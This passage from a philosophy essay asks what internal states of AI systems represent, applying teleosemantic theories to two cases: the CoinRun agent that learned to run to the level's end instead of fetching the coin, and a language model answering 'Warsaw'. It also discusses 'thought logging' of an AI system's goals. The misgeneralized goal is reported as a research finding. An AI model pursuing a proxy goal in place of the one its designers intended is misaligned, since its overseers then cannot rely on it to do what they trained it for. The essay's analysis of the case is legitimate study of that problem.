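During training, the coin and the end were both present every time K occurred, so counting those occasions cannot separate them. A single later level is enough to break the tie. If we count 1,000 training levels and 20 later ones, the end is present for all 1,020 occurrences of K and the coin for only 1,001. This is an extreme form of the reference-class problem, because whether K has a definite content at all depends on whether we count a handful of levels.

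What earned the reward was the coin. Given that the agent was heading for the end, it would have earned nothing if the coin had been missing, and it would have earned just as much if the coin had been there without the end wall. On Millikan's theory K therefore represents the coin, and it is false in 19 of every 20 later levels. (One could say instead that K represents "points here", since a gem that gave points would have served equally well. That is the dispute about flies and frog food again.)

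Shea's theory seems to give the same answer as Millikan's, because getting the coin is the outcome that training stabilized. Yetman's conditions seem to favor the end, because moving the coin doesn't affect how reliably the agent reaches the end but ruins its ability to get the coin. The answer therefore depends on whether we ask for robust behavior or for success.

On Neander's theory, K can't represent the coin if the coin never had any part in causing K. Training favored the agent for responding to the end of the level because the coin was there. The end corresponds to the frog's small, dark, moving things, and the coin to its food. Researchers could test what causes K by erasing the coin from a training level, and then the wall, and checking whether K still occurred. If K needed both, it might represent "coin by the wall", and something other than K would have to explain why the agent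 runs to the end when the coin is elsewhere.

### Optimal by what standard?

An artefact has no conditions that natural selection designed it for, so Tye needs another standard of optimal conditions. The obvious candidates are the conditions in which the artefact gets the best training score and those in which it does what its designers want.

For the agent in CoinRun, both standards give the same result. They favor levels with the coin at the end, where the agent both earns the reward and gets the coin. In those levels the coin and the end are in view at the same times, and K occurs if and only if they are in view. But Tye also requires that K occur because of what it represents. K would still occur if someone took the coin away, so it represents the end, and it is accurate even while the agent runs past the coin.

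The two standards give different results for the language model that answers "Warsaw". W is the state that leads to this answer. If the capital moved to Kraków, the model would score as well as before, because people would still write "Warsaw". By the training score, conditions would still be optimal. A state can't misrepresent in optimal conditions, so W can't represent that Warsaw is the capital. The designers, however, wanted correct answers, and by that standard conditions would be worse. W can then represent that Warsaw is the capital, and after the move it would misrepresent.

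The designers' purpose gives the more natural result, but it relies on their intentions, which themselves have content. *Teleosemantics & Swampman* gives the example of a hammer, which is for hitting nails only because people made it for that. Artefacts can be explained this way, but the account of the network then depends on a separate theory of what people's intentions represent.

It is also unclear whose purpose counts. Someone who builds an agent to play CoinRun presumably wants it to get coins. Langosco and colleagues wanted to find out what an agent would pursue when the coin was no longer at the end of the level, and their agent served that purpose well even though it missed the coin.

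The training score avoids both problems, since a program computes it and nobody has to interpret it. But it measures only what the designers managed to write into the program, and they chose that score because of what they wanted. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention a possible compromise, which is that the many choices developers make in designing and building a system may be a kind of selection. If developers keep the networks that answer correctly and discard the others, answering correctly explains why the surviving networks exist. We could then cite this history to say what those networks are for, without mentioning what the developers had in mind.

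### Goals and mistakes

The content we should attribute to the agent may depend on what we want to know. Chalmers proposes that researchers build "thought logging" systems, which would list an AI system's goals and judgments as it works. He notes that if content depends on a system's surroundings, researchers can't produce such a log from the system's internal workings alone. They would also have to decide which surroundings help determine content.

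For the agent in CoinRun, a log based on what earned reward might record the goal as "get the coin" throughout training, while a log based on what the agent was causally sensitive to might record it as "reach the end". From the second log, the researchers could have predicted, before they moved the coin, that the agent would go to the end without it. But that log would not show an error when the agent did so, and we would still have to mention the coin to explain why training produced such an agent.

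Chalmers's distinction between goals and judgments suggests a third possibility, that the agent has the goal of getting the coin but wrongly judges that the coin is at the end. In training, it would behave exactly like an agent whose goal was to reach the end. The two should differ when a coin is in plain view somewhere else, since an agent that wanted the coin and could recognize it would turn toward it. Langosco's agent mostly didn't. So either it didn't have that goal, or nothing in it could recognize a coin away from the end, and researchers would have to look inside the network to find out which.
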